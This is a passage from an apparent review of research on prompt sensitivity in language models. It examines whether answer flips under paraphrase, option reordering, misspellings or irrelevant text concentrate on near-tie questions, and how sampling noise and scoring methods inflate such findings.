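Gemma's shifts are larger, but its margins are probably wider too, so its answers are not necessarily less stable. Yu and colleagues had to divide Gemma's scores by about 2 to calibrate them, and Qwen's by about 1. Flips in the two larger Gemma models were also about as concentrated on low-margin items as those in the Qwen models. This fits the earlier point that stability depends on the margin relative to the typical shift.

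A better test of sensitivity would compare flipped and stable questions that started with the same margin. Reporting the average size of the shifts regardless of direction would also help.

Yu and colleagues designed this test mainly to compare misspelling a word with deleting it. Across all questions, margins were 0.15 to 0.85 higher with the misspelled words than without them, so a misspelled word usually still helped the model. On the flipped questions, however, deleting the words gave Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B margins about 1 to 1.5 higher than misspelling them did. For the other four models, the confidence intervals for the difference included zero.

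The misspellings may have misled the two Gemma models. But selection also affects this comparison. The misspelled versions are in the group because they scored badly, so other versions of the same questions would tend to score better.

### Predicting flips on chest X-ray questions

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested whether the entropy of a model's original answer predicts a flip under paraphrase. They used MedGemma-4B, a Google medical model that takes images and text. The questions asked whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding; 861 came from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 196 from MIMIC-CXR, an American one. Each PadChest question had about five paraphrases, and a question counted as flipped if any of them changed the answer.

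The model chose between yes and no. With two options, entropy always falls as the absolute logit margin grows, so both measures rank the questions in the same order from least to most certain. A test using entropy is therefore also a test of the decision margin.

The main results are for a version of the model that Sadanandan and Behzadan fine-tuned on 2,000 MIMIC-CXR questions to be both accurate and consistent. On PadChest, this training raised accuracy from 79% to 91% and reduced the share of flipped questions from 74% to 13%. Entropy predicted the remaining 114 flips with an AUROC of 0.823 (95% interval 0.778 to 0.864). The AUROC was almost the same on MIMIC-CXR, at 0.821. It averaged 0.828 across five versions of the model trained from different random seeds.

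How much flips concentrate among low-margin answers depends on the model. In the original model, 74% of answers flip, so the lowest-margin quarter can contain at most about a third of the flips, even if every answer in it flips. The concentration that Yu and colleagues found in French would be arithmetically impossible at that flip rate.

Some paraphrases in the set changed the expected answer. For example, a consistent model should often give opposite answers to "Is X present?" and "Can you rule out X?" The AUROC was 0.827 when Sadanandan and Behzadan removed paraphrases that changed the clinical question, and 0.826 when they also removed negated wordings, so these faulty paraphrases do not explain the result. The check is not very demanding, though, because 104 of the 114 flipped questions still counted as flipped under the strictest definition.

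The result also held for a second model, LLaVA-RAD-7B, which had an AUROC of 0.83 on PadChest and 0.905 on MIMIC-CXR after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, its AUROC on PadChest was higher, at 0.95, but Sadanandan and Behzadan warn against treating this as the better result, because that version answered yes to about 90% of the questions. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time rarely flips, and the few answers that do flip are its least confident, so they are easy to detect from entropy. An AUROC therefore needs to be read alongside the model's accuracy and flip rate.

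Low flip rates can be misleading for a similar reason. In PSF-Med, the benchmark that supplied the paraphrases, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that MedGemma-27B flipped on 9.4% of questions about whether a finding was present, compared with 18.2% for MedGemma-4B. But when they replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the larger model gave the same answer 85% of the time, and the smaller one 66%. Some of the larger model's stability may come from relying less on the image.

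An AUROC of 0.82 means that in about 18% of comparisons between a flipped question and a stable one, the stable question had higher entropy. One reason is that paraphrases differ in how far they move the margin. In PSF-Med, replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", produced flip rates of 6% to 8%. Changing how a question asks about presence, such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", produced rates of 25% to 35%. The general similarity of the two wordings was much less informative. Average similarity, where 1 is identical, was 0.966 for flipped pairs and 0.969 for stable pairs.

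Some wordings also push answers in a consistent direction. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a pattern of activity inside MedGemma-4B that was strong for formal questions such as "Is cardiomegaly present?" and weak for casual ones such as "Big heart?". When this activity was strong, the model tended to answer no.

In 158 flips selected for close study, removing the change in this pattern between the original question and its paraphrase recovered 45% of the lost margin on average, and it restored the original answer in 23 cases. In the shift model, this effect is a nonzero average shift $\mu$. If a question becomes more formal, a narrow "yes" is more likely to flip than an equally narrow "no", although the two answers have the same entropy.

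The medical results also depend on the quality of the paraphrases, which language models wrote and screened. Only 28 of the 861 PadChest questions have an individually reviewed paraphrase.

### Are wrong first answers less stable?

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, whether its first answer was wrong can serve as a rough substitute for uncertainty. Models tend to be less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, so the near-tie explanation suggests wrong answers should change more often under paraphrase.

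In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks. The models wrote free-form answers, and the researchers turned off random sampling so that differences would come from the wording. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. The *mismatch rate* is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differed from the majority result across the question's versions.

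On the mathematics benchmarks, where each answer is either right or wrong, the mismatch rate and the change in accuracy determine how many answers flipped in each direction. GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Its majority-vote accuracy was 0.4 points lower, and its mismatch rate was 3.1%. So about 1.75% of all questions went from right to wrong and 1.35% from wrong to right. Because the model had far fewer wrong answers to begin with, these similar shares of the benchmark amount to about 2% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones.

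The same calculation gives a higher rate for wrong answers in all 13 models on GSM8K. On the harder MATH-500, it does so in 10 of the 13. The clearest exception is LLaMA-3 8B, which first answered only 30% of the MATH-500 questions correctly. About 26% of its right answers became wrong and only 6% of its wrong answers became right. Many of its right answers seem to have depended on the wording, whereas most of the questions it got wrong were probably beyond it. (The MATH-500 sample has only 152 questions, so the strongest models had fewer than ten wrong answers each.)

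These rates understate how often wrong answers change, because they don't count switches from one wrong number to another. They are also a weak test of the near-tie explanation. When a very accurate model gets a question wrong at first, the error is often an unlucky result on a question it usually gets right, so the majority of paraphrases will tend to correct it. This fits a near-tie, but it does not show that the model's probabilities were close when it made the mistake.

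Results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, show that a model that rarely answers correctly can still be stable. Faghih and colleagues labelled each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen-3 1.7B and Qwen-2.5 7B each answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly, but their mismatch rates were 21.8% and 1.8%. Almost all of the Qwen-3 model's changes were therefore between giving a wrong answer and not attempting one. Qwen-2.5 7B declined about 97% of the questions in a subset of the benchmark, which made it stable but unhelpful, like the medical model that nearly always answered yes.

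Faulty paraphrases are another possible cause of flips, since a paraphrase that changes the question can change the answer even when the margin is wide. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, the mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for LLaMA-3 8B. The number of paraphrases also fell slightly, which may explain a little of the change. Still, paraphrases that changed the question may account for a noticeable share of the apparent flips in strong models, which rarely flip.

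The table compares the four main studies.

| Study | Design | Perturbation | Uncertainty measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | Questions grouped by sensitivity within each of three models, on CommonsenseQA | 12 prompt templates | Probability of the top answer token, averaged over the same templates | Highest confidence on the least sensitive questions |
| Yu and colleagues | Originally correct answers from six models, in four groups by margin | Missing accents and apostrophes, typing errors, at two intensities | Probability margin before the edit | Lowest-margin quarter contained 73–97% of correct-to-incorrect flips under light edits and 63–94% under heavy edits |
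| Sadanandan and Behzadan | Yes/no questions on chest X-rays, two fine-tuned models | About five paraphrases per PadChest question | Entropy of the original answer, equivalent to the absolute logit margin | AUROC of 0.82–0.83 on PadChest and 0.82–0.91 on MIMIC-CXR |
| Faghih and colleagues | Free-form answers from 13 models on four benchmarks | Automatically checked paraphrases | None; correctness of the first answer as a rough substitute | Wrong first answers changed correctness more often than right ones in all 13 models on GSM8K and 10 of 13 on MATH-500 |

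## Is a near-tie a property of the question, the prompt or the model?

A near-tie depends on the question, the prompt and the model. A question can have two plausible answers, a prompt can favour one of them, and a model's training determines how it scores each answer in that prompt. A margin measured with one wording therefore includes any effect of that wording. Option order shows the prompt's effect most clearly, because researchers can change the order without changing a word of the question or the answers.

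### Option order

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on questions from five benchmarks with the options in different orders. They used the correct answers to find the orders that most helped and most hurt each model. The *sensitivity gap* is the difference in accuracy between these best and worst cases, which equals the share of questions that a model answers correctly in some tested orders but not all.

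| Benchmark | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 gap | InstructGPT accuracy | InstructGPT gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 84% | 23 points | 72% | 43 points |
| Logical deduction | 92% | 13 points | 64% | 74 points |
| Abstract algebra | 57% | 53 points | 33% | 70 points |
| High school chemistry | 72% | 42 points | 45% | 67 points |
| Professional law | 66% | 25 points | 49% | 51 points |

The gap tends to be wider where the model makes more errors. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka call the correlation strong without giving a coefficient, but the one calculated from their accuracy figures is about 0.81 across the ten combinations of model and benchmark. There are clear exceptions, such as GPT-4 on law and InstructGPT on logical deduction, which have similar error rates (34% and 36%) but gaps of 25 and 74 points. Some of the correlation is arithmetic, since the model gets every question in the gap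 wrong in at least one option order. Each data point is a whole benchmark, so the correlation can't show that the uncertain questions are the ones that flip.

Their explanation is that uncertainty among the top two or three choices makes the answer sensitive to the order of the choices, and a bias toward certain positions then determines which of those choices the model picks.

The evidence for the first part is indirect. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. That figure means little without the rate for stable questions, because a model might answer yes to almost anything. *Order Matters*, a later summary of the work by Megagon Labs, reports that log-probabilities also supported the explanation, but gives no numbers.

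They also found that more than 60% of GPT-4's order-sensitive questions were order-sensitive in InstructGPT. This is weak evidence that near-ties belong to the questions. InstructGPT's sensitivity gap averages 61 points across the five benchmarks, so two unrelated sets of questions would overlap by about as much. (The exact overlap expected by chance depends on how many questions came from each benchmark.) Many of the affected questions could also differ between the models.

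Individual examples are better evidence that the question plays a role. Both models' answers wavered between "overpriced" and "expensive" on a question about what most items in retail stores are "even when they are on sale", and a person might hesitate between those words too.

To study the second part, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had each model rank the options, then kept only its top two or three, in their original order. Accuracy barely changed in most cases. GPT-4 scored 84% on CommonsenseQA both with two options and with all five. They take this as evidence of position bias, but it more directly shows that the weaker options had little influence on the choice.

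Moving the top two choices around tests position more directly. With five options, GPT-4 favoured an answer most when it was at A and its rival at E, while InstructGPT favoured it most when those positions were reversed. Putting the two choices next to each other usually reduced the effect. The placements meant to amplify the bias reproduced 20% to 72% of the original gap, compared with 1% to 38% for those meant to reduce it. However, in three of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, the amplifying placement had no more effect than the reducing one.

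### How a bias toward one letter flips a near-tie

In most multiple-choice prompts, the first option is always A, so a preference for a letter looks the same as a preference for a position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, which tested 20 models. They measured how much each model's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation across letters was 5.5 points. It was 5.1 when the letters were shuffled, so that B might mark the first option, and 1.0 when the letters were removed and the model wrote out its chosen option. The letters seem to cause most of this model's bias, although some other models still strongly preferred certain positions without them.

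Zheng and colleagues describe the bias with a simple formula. The model's probability for a letter is proportional to its prior preference for that letter multiplied by its belief in the option there. In logarithms, the two parts add:

$$\log P(\text{letter } i) = b_i + c_{\text{option at } i} + \text{constant},$$

where $b_i$ is the bias toward the letter and $c$ is the score for the option's content.

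Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model adds 0.5 to the score of option A and nothing to option B, and that in the retail question it gives "overpriced" a content score of 2.0 and "expensive" 1.8. With "overpriced" at A, "overpriced" wins by 2.5 to 1.8. If the options swap places, "expensive" wins by 2.3 to 2.0. The model chooses A both times, so its answer flips from "overpriced" to "expensive". The table compares this question with two others, and the margin it lists is the lead of the option with the better content score.

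| Lead in content score | Position of leading option | Margin before swap | Margin after swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | +0.7 | −0.3 | Flips |
| 2.2 | A | +2.7 | +1.7 | Stable |
| 1.2 | B | +0.7 | +1.7 | Stable |

Swapping the options flips the answer only if the lead in content score is smaller than the bias. The first and third questions start with the same measured margin, but only the first flips, because its margin depended on the favoured letter. In the shift model, the bias is a nonzero average shift $\mu$, whose sign depends on where the leading option started.

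Zheng and colleagues use the formula to estimate the bias without knowing any correct answers. They rotate a question's options until each has appeared once under every letter. Because every letter has then been paired with the same options, any difference between the letters' average log-probabilities must come from the bias. Their method, PriDe, averages this estimate over a small sample of questions, such as 5%, and removes it from the model's scores on the rest.

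On MMLU, PriDe changed about 12% of Llama-30B's answers and 10% of Llama-2-70B's. The models had usually given the changed answers low confidence, and the new answer was typically one of the model's original top two. This fits the near-tie explanation, but the method almost guarantees it, because subtracting a fixed bias can change an answer only if its margin is smaller than the difference in bias between the two letters.

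Averaging the model's probabilities over all rotations of each question's answer options is a fairer test, because it doesn't assume that the bias is the same for every question. This changed 25% of Llama-30B's answers and 17% of Llama-2-70B's, including some high-confidence ones. One fixed letter bias therefore doesn't explain every order effect, and some of the remaining effects are large enough to overturn wide margins.

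The bias depends on both the model and the prompt. On questions with the correct answers spread evenly across the four letters, Llama-30B chose A 35% of the time and D only 16%, while GPT-3.5-turbo favoured C. Each model's preferences were moderately similar across subjects. But when Zheng and colleagues added five worked examples to the prompt, Llama-30B went from avoiding C to favouring it.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their biases may differ in size from those of current models. Some order effects may also come from reading the answer off the first token, since *Look at the Text* argues that instruction-tuned models are more robust than they appear in first-token tests.

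### Prompts that leave the task unclear

Many studies of prompt sensitivity use minimal prompts, which present a text without instructions or a list of possible answers. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten such prompts with ten that named the task and the possible labels. The study tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models on film reviews, news topics and MMLU.

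Under the minimal prompts, the labels often had probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, as one would expect if the model went on writing about the film instead of classifying the review. (Pecher and colleagues call these probabilities logits, but they are softmax probabilities over the model's whole vocabulary.) For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, instructions raised the average probability of "negative" from 0.6% to 23% and of "positive" from 1.9% to 30%. Adding two examples per class to the minimal prompts raised them to 11% and 16%.

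Low probabilities for every label are not evidence of uncertainty between the labels, because the gap between them can still be large. If one prompt gives two labels 0.08% and 0.02%, the first is four times as probable as the second, a margin of 1.39 logits. If another prompt gives them 40% and 35%, the margin is only 0.13 logits. The second prompt produces the near-tie, although its labels are hundreds of times more probable.

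With minimal prompts, the base Llama-3.1-8B scored 69% on film reviews when Pecher and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two labels, but only 4% when they searched its written reply for a label. The labels were too improbable to appear in most replies, but their relative probabilities were still informative. For the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, instructions made both labels about 49 times more probable on average, but accuracy fell from 83% to 78% and varied more from prompt to prompt.

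Prompts with higher label probabilities were generally more accurate. The correlation between label probability and accuracy was 0.757 for Llama-3.1, 0.532 for Llama-3.2 and 0.337 for Llama-2. When Pecher and colleagues split the prompts into those with above-average and below-average label probabilities, the higher group was more accurate in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and prompt type. But these comparisons are between prompts, so they don't show which questions flip or how wide the margins are on individual questions.

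Minimal prompts may also cause errors by strengthening a model's preference for one label. Positive and negative reviews are about equally common in the dataset, but under minimal prompts Llama-3.1 gave "positive" three times the average probability of "negative". With instructions, the ratio was only 1.3. Like a preference for one letter, a preference for one label would flip narrow answers in a consistent direction. However, when Pecher and colleagues estimated this preference from an empty input and corrected for it, accuracy under minimal prompts rose by only about 1 point. Either the preference explains little of the problem, or an empty input is a poor way to measure it.

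They also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the model's hidden states. In the middle layers, the probes performed almost as well with minimal prompts as with instructions or examples, but their accuracy fell in the last layers. The model therefore contained the information needed for the answer even when the prompt led to a poor output. This does not show that the model uses that information, because the researchers trained the probes on correct labels. But it suggests that the prompt can cause a near-tie at the output even when the model has the information to separate the answers.

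### The wording of the answers

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* measures how much the phrasing of the answer options matters, using English models trained from scratch on ordinary documents and Spanish models trained from scratch on translations of the same documents. At one billion parameters, the English model scored 5.3 points higher than the Spanish one on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options. When the models wrote their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

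This suggests that much of the gap comes from how well the benchmark's wording matches each model's training text. For example, a model trained on more Brazilian Portuguese might score "ônibus" (bus) higher than the European "autocarro". Dividing the scores by length did not remove the gap, and dividing by the number of tokens widened it to 8 points. ParaEval, which scores each option by its best paraphrase, reduced the gaps between matched models to below 1 point.

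A second experiment shows how often wording can decide which answer a model picks. When the researchers replaced only the correct answer with its highest-scoring paraphrase, the one-billion-parameter models' accuracy on ARC-Easy rose by about 8 points. When they reworded only the wrong answers in the same way, accuracy fell by about 12 points. Accuracy moved in the same directions in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

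If the original wording is among the candidates, choosing the best of several wordings can only raise an option's score, so these directions are unsurprising. On that assumption, the correct answer was close enough behind on 8% of questions that a better wording made it win. On another 12%, its lead was small enough that better-worded rivals overtook it. Rewording one side could therefore change the result on about one question in five.

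These questions are near-ties only in the sense that their margins are small compared with a large shift, and most of that shift cancels out when every option gets its best wording. A question's margin can therefore look narrow or wide depending on how each option happens to be worded in the benchmark.

### Can training make answers more stable?

Stability depends on the margin relative to the typical shift, so training can reduce flips by widening margins or by shrinking the shifts. Researchers would have to measure both on the same questions before and after training to tell these two effects apart.

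Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer consistently across 4 to 15 prompt templates, without using correct labels. The first part of their method trains the model to give its majority answer in every template, skipping questions without a strict majority. The second part selects the templates in which the majority answer has the widest margin over the strongest alternative, and pulls the probabilities in the other templates toward those in the selected templates.

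Averaged over 11 datasets, the share of template pairs that gave the same answer rose from 67% to 78%. The F1 score, a single measure of two kinds of classification error, rose by 8.9 points. When Hejabi and colleagues trained the model on one dataset and tested it on another, agreement also rose in 64 of 80 pairings.

The gains in agreement varied widely. Agreement rose from 85% to 97% on StoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a story, but only from 47% to 50% on CommitmentBank, a small set of inference questions. High agreement sometimes accompanied poor performance. On a test of word meanings, the original model's agreement was already 85%, but its F1 score was only 11.

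Hejabi and colleagues' experiment shows fewer flips, but it doesn't establish that margins widened or that shifts between templates shrank, because the main results cover agreement and F1, and margins are used only to select templates during training. The first part of the method may widen margins, since it raises the probability of the majority answer in every template, while the second part should mainly reduce the shifts. Training with the first part alone raised agreement by 11.7 points, compared with 11.6 for the full method, so wider margins may account for much of the improvement. This is only a guess, because training every template toward the same answer could also make their probabilities more alike.

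The same is true of the fine-tuning by Sadanandan and Behzadan that cut flips on PadChest from 74% to 13%. They adjusted only layers 15 to 19 of the model's 34. Accuracy rose on PadChest but fell from 85% to 81% on the MIMIC-CXR questions. The choice of layers may matter, because a version with all 34 layers adjusted scored only 66% on PadChest, below the original model. Across five training runs with different random seeds, accuracy on PadChest ranged from 52% to 92%, so the large fall in flips may not be typical of the method.

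The flips that remained after training tended to fall on narrower margins. Training could have caused this either by pushing most answers further from the decision boundary or by reducing the shifts while leaving the margins alone, so that only answers with the narrowest margins could still flip. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not compare margins or shifts before and after training, so their result does not distinguish between these explanations.

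## How much of the link between uncertainty and flips comes from the way it is measured?

Answers to uncertain questions often differ between two runs of the same prompt, so a study can find that these answers change most even when the perturbation has no effect. This sampling noise can account for a large part of a reported correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) found that the correlation between uncertainty and change fell from about 0.66 to 0.21 when the two were measured on separate answers. The definition of entropy and the shape of the probability scale are two other reasons to expect a link before running any experiment.

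### Three built-in links

In a two-answer task, entropy and the absolute logit margin rank questions by uncertainty in the same order, so entropy will predict flips better than chance even if a perturbation moves every margin by a similar amount. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that this applies to their X-ray results. They treat the link as expected and its strength as their finding.

In the shift model, the margin can predict flips well even when every question is equally sensitive. On the imaginary benchmark with margins spread evenly from 0 to 10 logits, its AUROC is about 0.96 when $\sigma = 1$ and 0.80 when $\sigma = 4$. An AUROC of 0.82 is therefore no evidence that rewording moves uncertain answers further than certain ones, but it does show that the shifts were small enough, relative to the margins, for the margin to be a useful predictor.

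Measuring changes in probability instead of flips also creates a link with uncertainty, because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability more when it is near 50%. For example, a loss of 0.19 in log-odds lowers accuracy by almost five points if it starts at 50%, but by only one point if it starts at 95%.

Sampling noise can create a link even when there is no shift. Suppose that a researcher asks a question $n$ times with the original prompt and $n$ times with a perturbed one, then compares the two shares of correct answers. If the perturbation does nothing and the true chance of a correct answer is $s$, the average absolute gap is still roughly

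$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times \sqrt{\frac{2s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

With 20 answers per condition, the expected gap is about 0.13 for a question answered correctly half the time and about 0.05 for one answered correctly 95% of the time, so the uncertain question seems to change more than twice as much. With only one answer per condition, the uncertain question would switch between correct and incorrect half the time, and the 95% question about 10% of the time.

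Using the same answers to measure both uncertainty and change makes the problem worse. A question with a true accuracy of 95% might, by bad luck, get only 16 correct answers out of 20 in the original run, which makes it look uncertain. The next run will probably produce about 19 correct answers, so the same unlucky run also makes the question seem to have changed.

This noise is often large. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that variation between repeated answers usually added more uncertainty to the difference between two models' scores than the choice of questions did. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated sampling explained 34% of the variation in how much the models produced, while the prompt explained 4%. The prompt mattered more for the originality of the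 output, explaining 36% of the variation compared with 11% for repeated sampling.

### Meaningless text before the question

Zhang and colleagues placed about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", before benchmark questions. They used 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified, and 190 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Eight models answered each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it (two answers for each of ten different texts). The models ran at temperature 1, with reasoning off or at the lowest available setting.

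This experiment keeps the question the same, so its perturbation differs from a paraphrase. It also measures the change in the chance of a correct answer rather than answer flips, so a switch from one wrong answer to another does not count.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the accuracy on question $i$ with the added text minus the accuracy without it. *Instability* is the average size of this change, regardless of direction:

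$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|.$$

If accuracy rises by 30 points on one question and falls by 30 on another, the average change is zero but the instability is 30 points. *Worst-tail degradation* is the average drop in accuracy on the 10% of questions where accuracy falls most.

Sampling noise makes both measures positive even if the text has no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this *noise floor* by simulation. For each question, they drew both the "without text" and the "with text" answers at random from the 20 real answers without text. They repeated this 1,000 times, averaged each measure, and subtracted the averages from the observed values. The table shows the results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points except for accuracy.

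| Model | Accuracy without text | Change in accuracy | Raw instability | Noise floor | Corrected instability | Corrected worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
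| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Noise accounts for 18% to 48% of the raw instability here. On GPQA, it accounts for 5.3 of gpt-oss-120b's 6.6 points, and the rest is too small to distinguish from zero.

For most models, accuracy on the whole benchmark barely changed, while accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others. Exceptions include gemini-3.1-flash-lite, which gained 8.5 points on GPQA, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which lost 5.9 on SimpleQA. The most improved 10% of questions and the most degraded 10% accounted for 88% of the total movement in per-question accuracy.

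In one example, gpt-5.4 was asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9. Without the added text, it first gave the wrong answer, 19, then worked out that the sum was 20 and corrected itself. With the text, it added 11 and 9 to get 19 and kept the wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the noise floor is a rough correction. If accuracy on a question truly falls by 50 points, noise is as likely to make the fall look smaller as larger, so subtracting a noise allowance makes the estimate too small on average. As an alternative, they used half of the answers to select the worst 10% of questions and the other half to measure the fall, then averaged over many random splits. On MMLU-Pro, this *split-sample estimate* of worst-tail degradation was slightly higher than the subtraction estimate for every model. For gpt-5.4 it was 29.0 points, compared with 26.2 after subtraction and 36.8 with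 no correction.

### Does uncertainty still predict change?

Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the accuracy on a question without the added text. This measure is highest when the model is right half the time. Its rank correlation with the squared change was about 0.66 when they calculated both from all the answers.

They then split the answers. One group of answers without the text supplied the uncertainty score. The remaining answers supplied two separate estimates of the change, $d_1$ and $d_2$, which they multiplied. Because the errors in the two estimates are independent,

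$$\mathbb{E}[d_1 d_2] = \Delta_i^2.$$

If the text has no real effect on a question, the products average to zero, however noisy the estimates are. The square of a single estimate would never be negative, and it would be larger for uncertain questions.

The correlation fell to 0.21, partly because splitting the data removed bias and partly because each estimate now uses fewer answers, and noisier estimates correlate less. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.43 in the split data. The observed value is about half of that, so the true correlation could be near 0.5, although this calculation is approximate because the formula was designed for a different type of correlation. The raw figure was inflated, but a moderate association seems to remain.

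They also checked whether uncertain questions changed more only because their probabilities had more room to move. The correlation was again 0.21 when they measured change in log-odds. When they simulated the same log-odds shift of −0.19 on every question, the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.04. They conclude that the extra room does not fully explain the result.

These checks are less decisive than they look. The simulation used one small shift in one direction, whereas the real changes were often large and went both ways. Log-odds estimated from a few answers also miss changes on questions the model answers very confidently. If accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99%, the log-odds fall by 2.3, but the model will usually still get ten out of ten. Some correlation could therefore appear even if all questions were equally sensitive. That would be consistent with the near-tie explanation, which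 only requires that similar shifts cause more flips when margins are narrow.

Uncertainty did not predict whether the text would help or hurt. This also fits the shift model, in which a near-tie can flip in either direction. But $s(1-s)$ is the same at 20% and 80% accuracy, so this test would not detect a tendency for low accuracies to rise and high ones to fall.

The measure also counts a model as certain when it alternates between two wrong answers, because its accuracy is always zero. This matters most on Humanity's Last Exam, where gpt-5.4's accuracy averaged 11.5%. The test seems to cover only gpt-5.4, since it has one data point for each of the 1,690 questions.

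### Are the same questions unstable in every model?

Badly written questions don't seem to explain the changes. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether each question was ambiguous or lacked necessary information. Of the questions, 42% were flagged by at least one model and 5% by all three. The number of flags was uncorrelated with both the size and the direction of gpt-5.4's changes. This suggests that a model can be uncertain about a question that isn't ambiguous, although no human experts checked the flags.

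The changes were also uncorrelated across models, with an average correlation of 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Noise alone cannot explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues compared two halves of the same model's answers on MMLU-Pro, the changes correlated at 0.73 on average. They would therefore have detected even a modest similarity between models.

However, this comparison uses the direction of each change as well as its size. If the same question is a near-tie for two models, the text might help one and hurt the other, and these cases would cancel out in the average. The lists of the most improved and most degraded questions have the same limitation. The result shows that models don't share gains and losses, but comparing only the sizes of the changes would better test whether they share unstable questions.

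Different kinds of irrelevant text had partly similar effects on the same model. Zhang and colleagues tested letter strings, random tokens, web pages and earlier question-and-answer exchanges, and gpt-5.4's changes on MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of 0.37 between types of text.

### Sampled answers and logit readings

The rerun problem applies when researchers sample answers. If they read the logits directly, the same prompt gives the same probabilities each time, apart from small numerical differences. The French and X-ray studies read the logits, so the fall from 0.66 to 0.21 does not imply that their results would shrink similarly.

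Reading probabilities directly from the model also confirms that irrelevant text has a real effect. Zhang and colleagues read the probability of the correct option from several smaller models on 500 MMLU questions, with about 1,000 tokens of added text. This method has no sampling noise to subtract. Instability was 6.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 8.4 for gemma-4-12B-it. In Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the changes caused by different kinds of text correlated at 0.70. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the uncertainty test on these models, which would have avoided the sampling problem.

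A margin computed from logits still depends on the original wording, so a question's top answers may be nearly tied only in that wording. Researchers could test whether the question itself produces near-ties by measuring the margin with one wording and looking for flips between two others. The original margin is the right one for a user who wants to know whether the answer to one particular prompt will hold.

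Studies that sample their answers should calculate the margin and the flips from separate runs, and report how often answers change when the prompt stays the same. Otherwise, sampling noise could account for some or all of the correlation between margin and flips.

A similar comparison is needed when a study attributes flips to one kind of edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%. The first figure is therefore not by itself evidence of gender bias. They also reanalysed a study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests found a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. For that study, they also resampled answers to the unchanged prompts, which shows how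 often answers flip without any edit and so provides a baseline for the paraphrase flips.

### Flips produced by scoring

Averaging repeated runs reduces the variation between runs, but errors from how researchers score the answers remain until they try other scoring methods (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, 2026).

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that the scoring method causes much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, with random sampling turned off. Some templates labelled the options with letters and others with numbers, and some asked for a full sentence such as "I have chosen option [choice]". For multiple-choice questions, the conventional scoring method compared the probabilities of the answer options. In the alternative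 method, the model wrote its answer and another language model judged whether it matched the correct one.

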